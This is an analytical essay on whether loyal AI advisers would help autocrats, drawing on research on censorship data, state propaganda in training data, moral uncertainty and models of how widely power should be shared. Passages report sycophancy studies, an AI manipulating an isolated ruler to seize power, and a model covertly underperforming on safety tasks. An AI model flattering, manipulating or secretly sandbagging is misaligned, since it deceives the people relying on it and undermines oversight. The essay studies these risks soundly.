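China's leaders thought the 1958 harvest was nearly twice its true size because people who could have corrected them were afraid to. An AI adviser would have no career to protect and no family to threaten. If it could read every satellite image, sales record and hospital report in the country, and told the ruler exactly what it found, autocracy might lose one of its worst weaknesses.

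The historian Yuval Noah Harari put forward an early version of this idea in 2018. He argued that no central office in the twentieth century could process enough information to run a whole country well, so it helped to spread the work among many people. AI, he said, can process far more than officials could. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, quotes his warning that dictators' old handicap, their wish to concentrate all information and power, "may become their decisive advantage in the 21st century". China's leaders already hope to watch events through cameras and drones instead of relying on reports that pass through layers of officials.

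### The case for a secure ruler

Some writers on AI safety imagine a more extreme case, in which one person holds completely secure power and a loyal superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) answers that person's questions honestly. They think such a ruler would probably govern well.

They start by estimating that, under past dictators, famines caused by mismanagement killed at least ten times as many people as deliberate cruelty did. They argue that better information could have prevented many of those deaths. In 1959 China exported 4.16 million tonnes of grain that its government wrongly believed it could spare. At 200 kilograms per person, that grain would have kept about 20 million people alive for a year.

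The ratio depends on how one counts deaths that a ruler didn't want but was willing to accept. Mao's famine is hard to classify because Mao was partly responsible for his own ignorance, though that ignorance clearly made the famine worse.

A loyal AI would also remove the trade-off between ability and loyalty in Egorov and Sonin's model, where an able adviser is dangerous because he can tell when betraying the ruler would succeed. If a would-be successor could not tempt the AI with a reward, the ruler could safely have the best adviser available.

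The rest of the argument is about character. Past rulers spent their lives competing for power and often expected to die if they lost it, which gave them reasons to be cruel and suspicious. A ruler with a superintelligence would have nobody to fear, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. A fairly kind person might become a better one, given decades to reflect and an honest adviser to point out mistakes. Supporters of this view accept that some people would not improve however safe they felt, and put the risk of a truly horrible outcome at up to one in ten.

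No ruler has ever been that secure, so history can't settle the question, but it gives some reason for doubt. King Leopold II treated Belgians far better than he treated the Congolese, over whom he had much more power. Supporters reply that Leopold wanted the Congo's rubber, whereas a ruler with a superintelligence wouldn't need anyone's labour. That would remove a motive for exploiting people, but also a practical reason to keep them healthy, so their welfare would depend entirely on the ruler's goodwill.

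### Will the ruler ask?

Critics doubt that comfort improves people. Many people change their minds only after a failure or an argument they couldn't avoid, and a ruler with unlimited power could avoid both. The ruler might only need to tell the adviser "show me where I'm wrong", but could easily spend every day on something more enjoyable. One critic compares the ruler to a three-year-old who gets everything they ask for. The child would face a challenge only by asking for one, and might never grow up.

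The ruler might ban criticism before ever asking for it, so supporters can't rely on the answer that the ruler has a very long time in which to ask. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the ruler asks for thorough criticism and starts to improve, and a 4 in 1,000 chance that the ruler orders the AI never to criticise again. The request for criticism will then come first only about one time in five, however long the ruler lives.

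The adviser would influence the ruler's values as well as beliefs. An AI that favored consistency might point out that today's order contradicted yesterday's and offer to help reconcile them. Another might suggest, perhaps correctly, that the ruler would be happier as a Confucian or a Christian. Even if both were accurate about facts, their choice of which facts to raise could produce very different rulers over many years. The ruler's eventual values might therefore depend largely on whoever trained the AI.

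Harari has since become more doubtful that dictators would benefit. *Nexus*, his 2024 book, describes how the Roman emperor Tiberius withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what he heard from Rome. An AI trying to take power in a democracy would have to get past courts, newspapers and a parliament, but in a dictatorship it might need to manipulate only one person. A loyal AI would not pose this danger, but a ruler who gets all his information from the AI has no independent way to check that it is loyal.

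### The digital dictator's dilemma

Even an honest adviser needs honest data. Suppose a fraction d of the population is unhappy with the government, and each unhappy person keeps quiet with probability s. If everyone else posts online, the share of critics among the people who post is

d(1 − s) / (1 − ds)

Suppose 40 per cent of people in a frightened country are unhappy, and nine in ten of them keep quiet. Critics then make up 6.25 per cent of those who post. The figure is the same in a freer country where 10 per cent are unhappy and four in ten of them keep quiet. An AI that read a billion posts could measure this figure very precisely, but it couldn't tell from the posts alone which country they came from.

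Repression makes people hide what they think, which spoils the data an AI learns from. The political scientist Eddie Yang (not the Yang who studied China's policy trials) calls this problem the digital dictator's dilemma. He argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that the more repression there is, the less useful information the data contain and the worse the AI performs.

*The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* (Doctorow, 2023) describes how Yang tested this. Yang collected 10 million Chinese social media posts from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, before platforms had to censor many pandemic topics, and treated them as a record of what people really thought. He also obtained the model that a Chinese social media company used to decide which posts were politically sensitive. He used its scores to simulate people censoring themselves or disguising their opinions,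 then measured how well an AI trained on the altered posts recognised sensitive ones.

The AI became less accurate as the simulated repression increased. It did worst in a simulated crisis, when people suddenly said what they thought, because its training data contained few examples of such frankness. More posts from the same censored source hardly helped. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which China's government couldn't censor, made the AI significantly more accurate, but still much less accurate than an AI trained on the uncensored posts. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, point out that free countries therefore supply data that autocracies can use for repression.

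The original posts were probably not a full record of people's opinions either. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the new disease, and many users had already learned to be careful. This doesn't undermine the main comparison, which is between more and less censored versions of the same posts. A bigger limitation is that the AI had to recognise posts a censor would want to remove, while a ruler's adviser would have a wider task and many more sources.

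Fear distorts some of those sources much less than others. Satellites can measure a rice crop whatever the farmers say, and electricity use can show that a factory has closed. An AI could probably have told Mao that the harvest was far below 375 million tonnes, but it would have had more trouble telling him how many peasants would rebel if they got the chance.

### Better models and cleverer questions

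Language models have improved greatly since Yang's 2023 test. A model trained on much of the world's writing has learned how people complain in free countries, and may correctly interpret a political joke that wasn't in its training data. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, told TechCrunch that language models would make state control of information much more efficient and precise.

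Improvements in AI haven't removed the problem so far. Law (2026) writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that Chinese platforms use AI to flag posts but still need people to judge the ambiguous ones. Foreign data are only partly useful because people in China use puns and coded phrases that seldom appear elsewhere. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, takes some hope from this, but censorship can still work very quickly. In September 2025, microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. When a WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about Xi's "immortality", the message never arrived. Blocking such jokes also removes evidence of what people think of Xi.

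In *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*, a discussion published by Truex, the political scientist Jennifer Pan says nobody knows whether the new models will make it cheaper for regimes to process information. The models also generate far more text for regimes to sort through.

A capable enough adviser might learn what people think even when they stay silent. It could notice who had stopped posting online or moved their savings abroad. Autocrats already run opinion polls whose results only officials may see, and an AI could interview every citizen in private. But to answer honestly, people would have to believe that the ruler's AI wouldn't identify them to the police. The better it was at detecting hidden critics, the less reason they would have to believe this, and the more carefully they would behave around any device it might be using to watch them.

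Arresting innocent people whom an AI wrongly flags as threats would also give others a reason to hide their opinions, which would make the next prediction harder. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Lian and a co-author argue that any system for predicting threats must choose between more false alarms and more missed threats, and that more data and better engineering can't remove this choice. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 10 million are planning a revolt. On a sensitive setting, an AI catches 990 of them but also flags 1 per cent of everyone else, or about 100,000 innocent people. On a strict setting, it flags only about 1,000 innocent people but misses 400 of the plotters. More data and better engineering could make both kinds of error rarer, though, so a much better AI would still be very useful to the ruler.

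The ruler could get better data by no longer punishing critics. But people would believe a promise to stop only if something, such as an independent court, prevented the ruler from breaking it.

### Propaganda that comes back as advice

A system can also make its own errors worse if people act on them. In an example Doctorow describes, the researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac gave a policing program the 2010 drug arrest records from Oakland, California. It recommended that police look for drugs in a mainly Black, working-class neighbourhood, although a national survey indicated that people used drugs all over the city. When the researchers simulated police following this advice, the additional arrests in that neighbourhood strengthened the program's recommendation.

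In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that autocracies are especially vulnerable to such loops. Officials falsify data that affect their careers, an AI learns from the data, and the ruler acts on the AI's conclusions. Democracies have the same problem, but outsiders can criticise the results more openly, as Lum and Isaac did. In his 2023 post on Harari, Farrell calls the 2022 essay's arguments "plausibility claims" and says that Yang independently tested a similar argument.

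Later research shows how a government's words can reach an AI it doesn't control. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of Chinese-language training documents and found that at least 3.1 million of them, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent.

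To test whether such material changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an openly available model, on scripted news. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human judges who didn't know which answer was which rated GPT-3.5's answer to the question in Chinese as more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for questions that weren't about China.

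The difference was no smaller in larger models. An AI judge chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese 72.6 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for the more capable GPT-4o. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models asked in the local language also tended to describe governments more favourably where the press was less free. Other differences between languages could explain part of this pattern, and all these models are now old. Waight and colleagues say it is unclear whether future systems will be affected in the same way.

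A ruler who consulted such a model in his own language might therefore mistake his own propaganda for independent advice. He could check by asking the same question in several languages and looking into any differences. He could also ask the model whether its answer was truthful. In experiments with models trained to give censored answers, this question often exposed the false ones. Both methods work best for a ruler who already suspects that something is wrong.

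### Would the adviser flatter?

An AI may also have accurate information and not report it. Researchers use "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to give users the answers they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. People who received flattering answers rated them more highly and trusted the model more.

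Models can also change their answers when users object. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues challenged three chatbots' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The chatbots switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in about 15 per cent of cases and from a wrong answer to a correct one in about 44 per cent, so objecting was often useful. But a ruler who objects only to bad news would mostly push the model from correct answers to wrong ones.

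Training a model on users' approval encourages flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. One cause was that the company had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. A ruler's personal AI adviser might learn from the ruler's approval alone.

The more bad plans such an adviser approved, the less its approval would reveal about any plan, as with the applause of Nero's audiences.

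Supporters of the secure ruler expect this problem to disappear as AI improves. They argue that a superintelligence must distinguish truth from wishful thinking to plan well, so it would flatter the ruler only if asked to, and the ruler would remember having asked. But an adviser that knows the truth won't necessarily report it. A courtier who knew that a war was going badly might still say it was going well, and better judgment might make him a more convincing flatterer. A capable model might also mislead its user in ways other than flattery. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without saying so.

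The ruler's memory isn't much protection either, since someone who told an adviser to "be more constructive" might remember saying it but not think of it as a request for flattery. Critics also doubt that rulers would accept an AI that argued with them, and cite the US government's refusal to accept restrictions on how it used Anthropic's models. That is weak evidence, since a government can want an AI that obeys orders without wanting one that lies.

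Testing an AI for flattery is easier than testing a courtier. A ruler could submit the same plan to two copies of the AI, once as his own and once as a rival's, and compare the answers. The second copy can start with no memory of the first conversation, which a courtier would remember. With many plans, this would show how much the AI's judgment depended on whose plan it was, unless it recognised the test.

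### What even a perfect adviser can't do

If researchers solved all these problems, the adviser would be loyal, honest and far better informed than any official, and it could correct many mistakes. It would have known that Ryazan's meat was missing, and it could have told Chinese ministers how much of a policy trial's success came from the extra money spent on it. It could also warn a ruler that a planned war would probably last years instead of days. For mistakes like these, the claim that AI would cure an autocrat's ignorance seems right.

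A ruler still has to ask for an adviser's information and act on it. If a ruler asks about a failing policy 80 per cent of the time and acts on bad news half the time, a perfect adviser would lead to a correction in only 40 per cent of cases. An adviser that was right 90 per cent of the time would lead to one in 36 per cent, so perfecting the adviser would add only four percentage points. Letting the adviser raise problems unasked could increase the figure to 50 per cent, but only while the ruler allowed it.

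Putin and Mao both ignored warnings. A superhuman adviser might have been more persuasive than Peng Dehuai was at Lushan, and might have found an argument for ending the purges that appealed to Mao's self-interest. But if Mao had still refused, an adviser that stayed loyal would have had to help him carry out the next campaign.

A better adviser makes things worse when the ruler has bad aims. In Acemoglu's example of Stalin and Ukraine, a perfect adviser could have found the grain that peasants hid. An AI that refused to find it would protect the peasants, but it would then limit the ruler's power as well as inform him.

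The ruler in this arrangement is also the only person who can act on the AI's advice. When journalists report a famine in a democracy, opposition politicians can use the news against a government that would rather ignore it. If the AI also gave its findings to a parliament with the power to dismiss the ruler, his refusal to listen would do much less damage, but he would no longer be an autocrat.

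## Uncertainty about values

A ruler with a perfect adviser and good intentions could still have the wrong aims. Mill's example in *On Liberty* is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, an absolute monarch who was learned, gentle and devoted to his duties. Mill says Marcus authorised the persecution of Christians because he sincerely believed their religion would pull society apart. (Historians doubt that he ordered much of it himself.) He would not have learned from better reports from the provinces that his values were wrong.

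Fallibilism is the view that any belief, including a moral one, may be wrong. If it is true, letting one set of values determine the whole future is risky, however good those values seem today. Sharing power among people with different values is one way to avoid that risk.

### Mill on silencing opinions

Mill considers what a society loses by suppressing an opinion. If the opinion is true, people lose the chance to correct a mistake, and the censors have assumed they are infallible. A false opinion may still contain some truth. Mill thought Rousseau's attacks on civilisation were further from the truth than the views they challenged, but that they included truths admirers of progress had missed. Even if the opinion is entirely false, people who never hear it will forget why the correct view is right and will hold it as "a dead dogma".

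Mill argues that we can rely on a belief because it has survived every attempt to refute it, but not if we forbid the attempts. Even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence if nobody were allowed to question it. He is answering the objection that governments already act on uncertain beliefs whenever they set a tax or fight a war, so they may also ban opinions they think dangerous.

This is a good answer about evidence, but it doesn't show that every censor claims to be infallible. A government might admit a 5 per cent chance that an opinion is true and still think it harmful enough to suppress. Mill replies that people can dispute an opinion's harmfulness as much as its truth, so the censor needs open debate to judge that too. This reply should make censors less confident, though some might still be confident enough to suppress the opinion.

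Mill's argument also protects discussion more than power. A ruler who let everyone speak, considered every objection and then decided alone would satisfy it.

### How likely are we to be wrong?

Past societies made terrible moral mistakes while thinking well of themselves. Slavery was common in the ancient world and remained legal in the United States until 1865. No self-governing country let women vote in national elections until New Zealand did in 1893. Careful thought did little to prevent such mistakes. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, points out that Immanuel Kant, one of the most influential moral philosophers, thought that women had no place in civil society and that some races had less moral worth than others. John Stuart Mill argued for women's equality, but accepted despotic rule over peoples he called barbarians and worked for the East India Company for 35 years.

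Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our society, like past ones, is probably committing a moral catastrophe, by which he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society share responsibility. The Romans made real progress by abolishing human sacrifice, and congratulated themselves on it, but they still crucified people and owned slaves. Williams expects our descendants to notice similar gaps in our values. Some generation may be the first to get everything right, but he thinks it is unlikely to be ours, because that generation's parents will probably have got nearly everything right, and our parents did not.

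Whenever two societies disagree about a moral question that has a right answer, at least one of them is mistaken. This is true even if the present values by which we judge the Romans are mistaken, because if the Romans were right about slavery, we are wrong about it.

Williams's other argument does not rely on history. Suppose we are 95 per cent confident that each of 15 practices, such as our treatment of prisoners or of the world's poor, is not a moral catastrophe. If the 15 judgments are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 per cent. Some possible mistakes exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently. If all 15 possible mistakes excluded each other, the chance of avoiding every one would be 25 per cent. But if the judgments were either all correct or all mistaken, because they rested on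 one moral outlook, the chance would be 95 per cent.

The 46 per cent figure depends heavily on Williams's assumption of independence. He thinks the real list has many more than 15 items, and some of the stakes are enormous. Americans slaughter about 100 million pigs a year, so if killing a pig were a hundredth as bad as killing a person, this would be as bad as killing a million people a year.

### From doubt to dispersed power

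Williams recommends faster intellectual progress and a society flexible enough to change course once it discovers a mistake. He doesn't conclude that we should disperse power. He even considers speeding up research through less privacy and more austere lives, which a strong central government might find easier to impose.

Doubt about values doesn't by itself justify dispersing power, as two events of 1861 show. Tsar Alexander II freed more than 20 million Russian serfs by decree, while the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery if enough states had ratified it. American slaveholders had used their share of power to protect slavery, and it took a civil war to end it. But Russia's serfs had depended on the will of one man, and earlier tsars had extended serfdom.

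Dispersed power helps correct moral errors only if people who reject the prevailing values can act on their own, better values tend to win in open contest, and the errors aren't yet permanent.

Being able to act on a moral view matters because an example can persuade people whom an argument would not. Pennsylvania began abolishing slavery in 1780, and Wyoming Territory gave women the vote in 1869, so people elsewhere could see what followed. A ruler who allowed criticism but not independent action would prevent such trials. But the same local powers let southern states keep slavery, and enslaved people had no share in those powers. Dispersed power is therefore a poor safeguard for victims who hold none of it. Animals and future generations will never hold any, so they depend on others to act for them. In an example from Williams, a philosopher may know that conscious beings deserve protection,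 a scientist that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer how to make safer nets. Their knowledge saves dolphins only if it reaches the fishermen or a legislature that can regulate them.

It is harder to show that better values tend to win. Mill himself calls the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood, and says that rulers put down the Reformation at least twenty times before Luther. In his view, truth's only real advantage is that people keep rediscovering it until it appears at a favourable moment. But people also rediscover errors. Williams fears that we lack a working marketplace of ideas, since many people reject well-established science and even the experts disagree about ethics.

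The spread of a moral view doesn't show that it is better, either. Moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, sometimes cite growing agreement as evidence that such facts exist. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* replies that a historical trend towards agreement isn't enough, because people may have converged for reasons unrelated to the view's merits. Conquest, for example, can spread a moral code.

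Still, the case for openness requires only a tendency for norms to improve. Suppose each generation with the worse of two norms has a 10 per cent chance of replacing it with the better one, and each generation with the better norm has a 5 per cent chance of losing it. In the long run, society will have the better norm two-thirds of the time. If the two chances were equal, it would have the better norm only half the time, and a society that already had it would be wise to make it permanent.

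Dwarkesh Patel raised a similar worry with the philosopher William MacAskill on the Dwarkesh Podcast. If abolition and feminism were lucky gains in a random walk, we might lose them over centuries of further reflection. MacAskill agreed that our values are probably better than history would produce on average if it were rerun, but denied that moral progress is generally a random walk. History has run only once, so nobody knows how strong the tendency towards better values is.

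Permanence matters because sharing power can't undo lock-in. In the example with a 10 and a 5 per cent chance, freezing society's norms at a random moment would preserve the bad norm a third of the time. Williams therefore prefers laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them. He criticises the amendment that wrote Prohibition into the US Constitution, because later legislators who knew more about its effects needed a supermajority to repeal it. Doubt about values is a better argument for letting people speak and try alternatives than for giving many people a veto, because vetoes protect old errors as well as good laws.

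### A society that can still change direction

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill responds to this uncertainty by proposing that we aim for a "viatopia", a society that isn't yet ideal but is well placed to reach something close to the best possible future, even though nobody knows yet what that future would look like. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around even if they don't know where they should end up.

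MacAskill contrasts this with designing an ideal society, since past utopias often look appalling to later generations. He also contrasts it with Popper's piecemeal engineering. He thinks the arrival of superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, and that solving the most urgent ones individually gives no way to choose between them.

A viatopia would have things that are useful for almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep a wide range of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values and organise debate so that better arguments win over time. MacAskill calls the list provisional. He treats the success of better views as something to work towards, whereas a simple argument from open contest would assume it. But the list doesn't clearly settle which goals should come first.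 MacAskill asks whether we should speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer, but the list includes both abundance and safety.

MacAskill defends dispersed power in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, though the definition of viatopia doesn't mention it. He thinks any single actor probably has the wrong moral view, even after reflecting on it. A sole ruler is also less likely to reflect, because people usually question their values when they have to deal with others. But dispersing power to avoid moral error is no use if it leads to extinction first, and MacAskill acknowledges a serious argument that the world may be safer with very few powerful actors if any of many could build a catastrophic weapon.

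MacAskill compares a viatopia to the convention that wrote the US Constitution, which set a procedure for making decisions and left most decisions open. The Constitution also shows how hard it is to keep values out of a procedure, because it barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and prohibited amending that clause before then.

### Living together without agreement

MacAskill hopes that an open society will find better values. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, doubt that a society should count on this. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity. They criticise what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics. They think an approach to AI safety can work without this axiom, just as mathematicians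 can replace Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and still get a consistent geometry.

They borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt of many colours. In their use of it, the patches are communities with different values, and the stitches are courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. People can obey a ruling they dislike without sharing the judge's values, because they accept the court's authority, fear the police or think resistance is not worth it.

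On this view, society should have several centres of power because groups that depend on each other have to compromise, and because no person, company or AI can then dominate the rest. Leibo and colleagues would also let different communities shape the AI systems they use, within limits set by the wider society. This is mainly an argument about keeping the peace, so it doesn't depend on better values prevailing.

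But the people who hold power can keep the peace at the expense of those who don't. Compromises over slavery held the United States together for decades by ignoring the interests of the enslaved. Leibo and colleagues accept that societies need some firm rules, such as the condemnation of war crimes. One of their examples of obedience without agreement is the desegregation of American schools, which the federal government enforced against the wishes of many local communities. Somebody had to decide that those communities couldn't keep segregation, and the aim of living together peacefully doesn't determine which norms a community may keep.

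### Bad values and permanent pluralism

Sharing power widely makes it less likely that people with cruel values will control everything, but more likely that they will control something. Formal models can help to weigh these two risks. Bargaining between groups creates another risk. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that people with different values could achieve a great deal by trading, but that threats could cancel the gains. A group that wants resources from others might threaten to do something they find horrifying, even if it doesn't want to do it for its own sake. A ban on such threats would help only if someone had enough power to enforce it on every group.

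Fallibilism also applies to the belief that we should share power. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that every democratic procedure rests on moral assumptions that some people might reasonably reject, such as that all votes should be equal. A vote can't justify those assumptions without relying on them.

The best reply is that sharing power is usually the easier mistake to reverse, because a society that shares power can concentrate it later, while a ruler with permanent power may never give it back. So someone who can't decide between the two has a reason to start by sharing it. But any delay prolongs the harm to the victims of today's errors. The reply is also less convincing if pluralism itself becomes permanent, and MacAskill wants the structures of a viatopia to be hard to overturn.

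Diversity would matter much less if everyone who reflected carefully reached the same values, because a single ruler who reflected carefully and acted on the result would do as well as many people. Moorhouse and MacAskill think partial agreement combined with compromise is a more likely route to a very good future than complete agreement. Leibo and colleagues cite disagreements that seem to survive education, information and time to think. These disagreements are evidence against quick agreement, but they can't show what people would conclude under ideal conditions, which nobody has ever had.

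### If there is no moral truth

Williams addresses his article to fellow moral realists. If there are no moral facts, a society can't be wrong about them, so it has no moral errors for dispersed power to correct.

Steingrüber and Baum examine this problem in the debate over who should choose the values of AI systems. People are unsure whether moral facts exist, whether the same ones hold for everyone, and whether anyone can know them. People who want the public to choose often appeal to this uncertainty, since nobody can prove that one set of values is correct. Yet if they also claim that a large vote would probably find the right values, they rely on Condorcet's theorem, which assumes that a right answer exists. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, because someone who thinks there may be moral facts could support a vote as a way to help find them if they exist.

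Even then, the theorem gives no reason to prefer the public to experts, because experts can vote too. If 101 independent experts were each right with probability 0.6, their majority would be right 98 per cent of the time. Adding everyone else's votes could raise that by at most two percentage points, and would lower it if most people did worse than chance. Defenders of democracy would need evidence that the experts share mistakes that the public doesn't.

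A single ruler can also allow for moral uncertainty without sharing power. Steingrüber and Baum discuss a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which weights each moral theory by how likely it is to be true. Suppose a ruler is 80 per cent sure that a farming practice is harmless and worth 10 units, but sees a 20 per cent chance that it is a grave wrong worth −100. The expected value is 8 − 20 = −12, so under this rule the ruler should ban the practice despite thinking it probably harmless.

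The rule is only as good as the probabilities the ruler assigns to moral theories. A theory the ruler has never considered gets no weight, and one the ruler despises may get too little. It is also unclear how to measure value under different moral theories in the same units. Sharing power gives weight to other people's judgments, including those the ruler would have dismissed.

Moral sceptics can recognise some kinds of error without believing in moral facts. Defenders of slavery and opponents of women's education, for example, made false claims about what people could do, and many also broke principles they professed. But a sceptic can't say that a society with consistent values and accurate beliefs has made a moral error, however cruel it is. To justify dispersing power in such a society, a sceptic needs a reason other than correcting errors, such as keeping the peace.

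### Could AI settle the matter?

Mill's argument depends partly on human limits. He thought very few people are impartial enough to balance opposing truths, so the balance has to come from a struggle between rival parties. An AI might be impartial enough to balance them alone. It could also meet Mill's test for trustworthy judgment better than any person, by studying every serious objection to its views. Where our moral uncertainty comes from ignorance or inconsistency, such an AI could remove much of it.

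People would still have to choose which AI to trust, and they have no set of known correct answers against which to check its moral judgments. Suppose one AI concluded that animals' interests count as much as ours, and another that they count for very little. People would have to choose between them partly by using the values they were unsure about. Consulting the AIs might reduce their uncertainty, but much of it would become uncertainty about which AI to trust. Agreement between the AIs would be only weak evidence that they were right if companies had trained them on similar data.

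Very few people may also make the choice. MacAskill told Wiblin that a handful of AI companies now set the character of systems that advise millions of users on ethics and politics. He would prefer AIs that help people reflect and have some widely shared concern for others over AIs that promote a particular moral view. He also suggests that if several democracies wrote an AI's principles together, they would be unlikely to make it loyal to one head of state. Writing the principles jointly would protect against a coup, but less well against moral errors that all the countries share.

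Steingrüber and Baum suggest ensuring that AIs with different values are always available. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat, its user can switch to another assistant or go to the shop. These alternatives would also prevent one AI's moral mistake from binding everyone. For this to work, different brands of AI would need to have different values, and people would need to remain able to switch once AI runs shops, banks and governments.

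## Models of how many people should hold power

The case for sharing power among people with different values doesn't settle how many people should share it. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) addresses this question with a few simple models of a future in which AI has made vast resources available, including distant galaxies. It estimates that the best number of powerholders, meaning people with a real share in deciding what happens, is between about 10,000 and 1,000,000, assuming they differ from each other as much as two people picked at random today. The author calls these figures very sensitive to guesses and thinks the true optimum is probably higher, partly because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the likelihood that it would end up with the wrong people.

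### A few people with the right values

One model, which Forethought credits to MacAskill, has three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas", named after the Buddhist ideal of someone who works to free all beings from suffering, want to fill the universe with flourishing societies. In the model, this is the correct aim. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space empty or filling it with copies of themselves. "Easygoers", who make up nearly everyone else, want a good life in the Milky Way and hardly care what happens beyond it.

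Suppose the world auctions its galaxies. The easygoers bid for the nearby ones, so the distant ones stay cheap, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide those between them. The value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share, or zero if there are no bodhisattvas. If a random person is a bodhisattva with probability p and a rival with probability q, the expected value with N powerholders is

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ]

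The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one powerholder wants the distant galaxies, and p/(p + q) is the share that bodhisattvas can then expect.

Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. With a single powerholder, the expected value is 0.0001, where 1 is the best possible future. It rises to about 0.01 with a hundred powerholders, 0.43 with 10,000 and 0.50 with a million. While there are few powerholders, each extra one adds a chance of including a bodhisattva. Once the group almost certainly includes people who want the distant galaxies, newcomers bring in bodhisattvas and rivals at the same rate. The expected value therefore levels off at p/(p + q), where p and q are the proportions of bodhisattvas and rivals in the population, which is one half here. Adding more people after that makes the outcome more predictable but doesn't raise its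 expected value.

Nobody knows how common bodhisattvas are. Forethought guesses that between 0.1 and 50 per cent of people are strongly committed to doing good with most of their resources, that 10 to 50 per cent of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1 to 100 per cent of those have the right moral intuitions to begin with. Multiplying these guesses gives a rate between one in a million and one in four. A handful of powerholders is enough if the rate is one in four and rivals are equally common, but about a million are needed if the rate is one in a million. Forethought therefore expects each tenfold increase in powerholders to add a similar amount of value, until there are between 100,000 and a million of them.

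The benefit depends on easygoers giving up the distant galaxies for little in return. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. The collector could buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money. Moral trade works the same way when people with different moral views each give up something that matters less to them.

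Without easygoers, the number of powerholders would not affect the expected value. If everyone who wasn't a bodhisattva were a rival, a single ruler would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of using everything well, and a billion powerholders would use about one 10,000th of everything well, so the expected value would be 0.0001 in both cases.

### Goods that everyone values a little

Easygoers may become rare in a very rich world. Once people have all the comfort they want, they may spend the rest of their wealth on projects that nobody else values and that can absorb any amount of resources. Two such people would gain little from ordinary moral trade, because even if they found a use for their galaxies that satisfied both almost perfectly, each would get only about twice as much as before.

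Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) proposes another kind of deal. A moral public good, such as an end to factory farming, is something that many people want for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit personally. Suppose each of a million people owns a galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with happy civilisations that everybody values. Each person values a galaxy of happy civilisations a thousandth as much as a galaxy of their own simulations. Acting alone, each gets one unit of value from their own simulations. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each gets a million times a thousandth, or 1,000 units.

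More generally, if people value a shared good at a fraction m of a private one, the deal is worthwhile only if N is at least 1/m. When m is a thousandth, 100 powerholders would each get only 0.1 units from the deal, so they would keep their simulations. In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought guesses that m lies between one in a million and one, with each order of magnitude equally likely. A thousand powerholders would then have an even chance of being enough, and a million would always be enough. But according to the earlier essay on moral public goods, values of m as low as one in a few billion are also somewhat plausible. In that case, it could be worth sharing power among billions of people.

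Even a thousandfold gain doesn't ensure that people will cooperate. Anyone who kept their own galaxy for simulations would gain one unit and lose only a thousandth, so everyone has a reason to leave contributing to others. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs would remove this temptation, but a single refusal would block it. If each of a million people had a 99.999 per cent chance of signing, the chance that all of them would sign would be about 1 in 22,000. If the contract needed only 90 per cent of them to sign, each person could again hope that the others would contribute. Some people might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that they wouldn't be asked to contribute.

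Forethought favours spreading power widely while keeping a government that can tax everyone to fund the shared goods they vote for. This supports giving many people a vote but counts against giving each person full control of their own resources or a veto over those taxes and spending.

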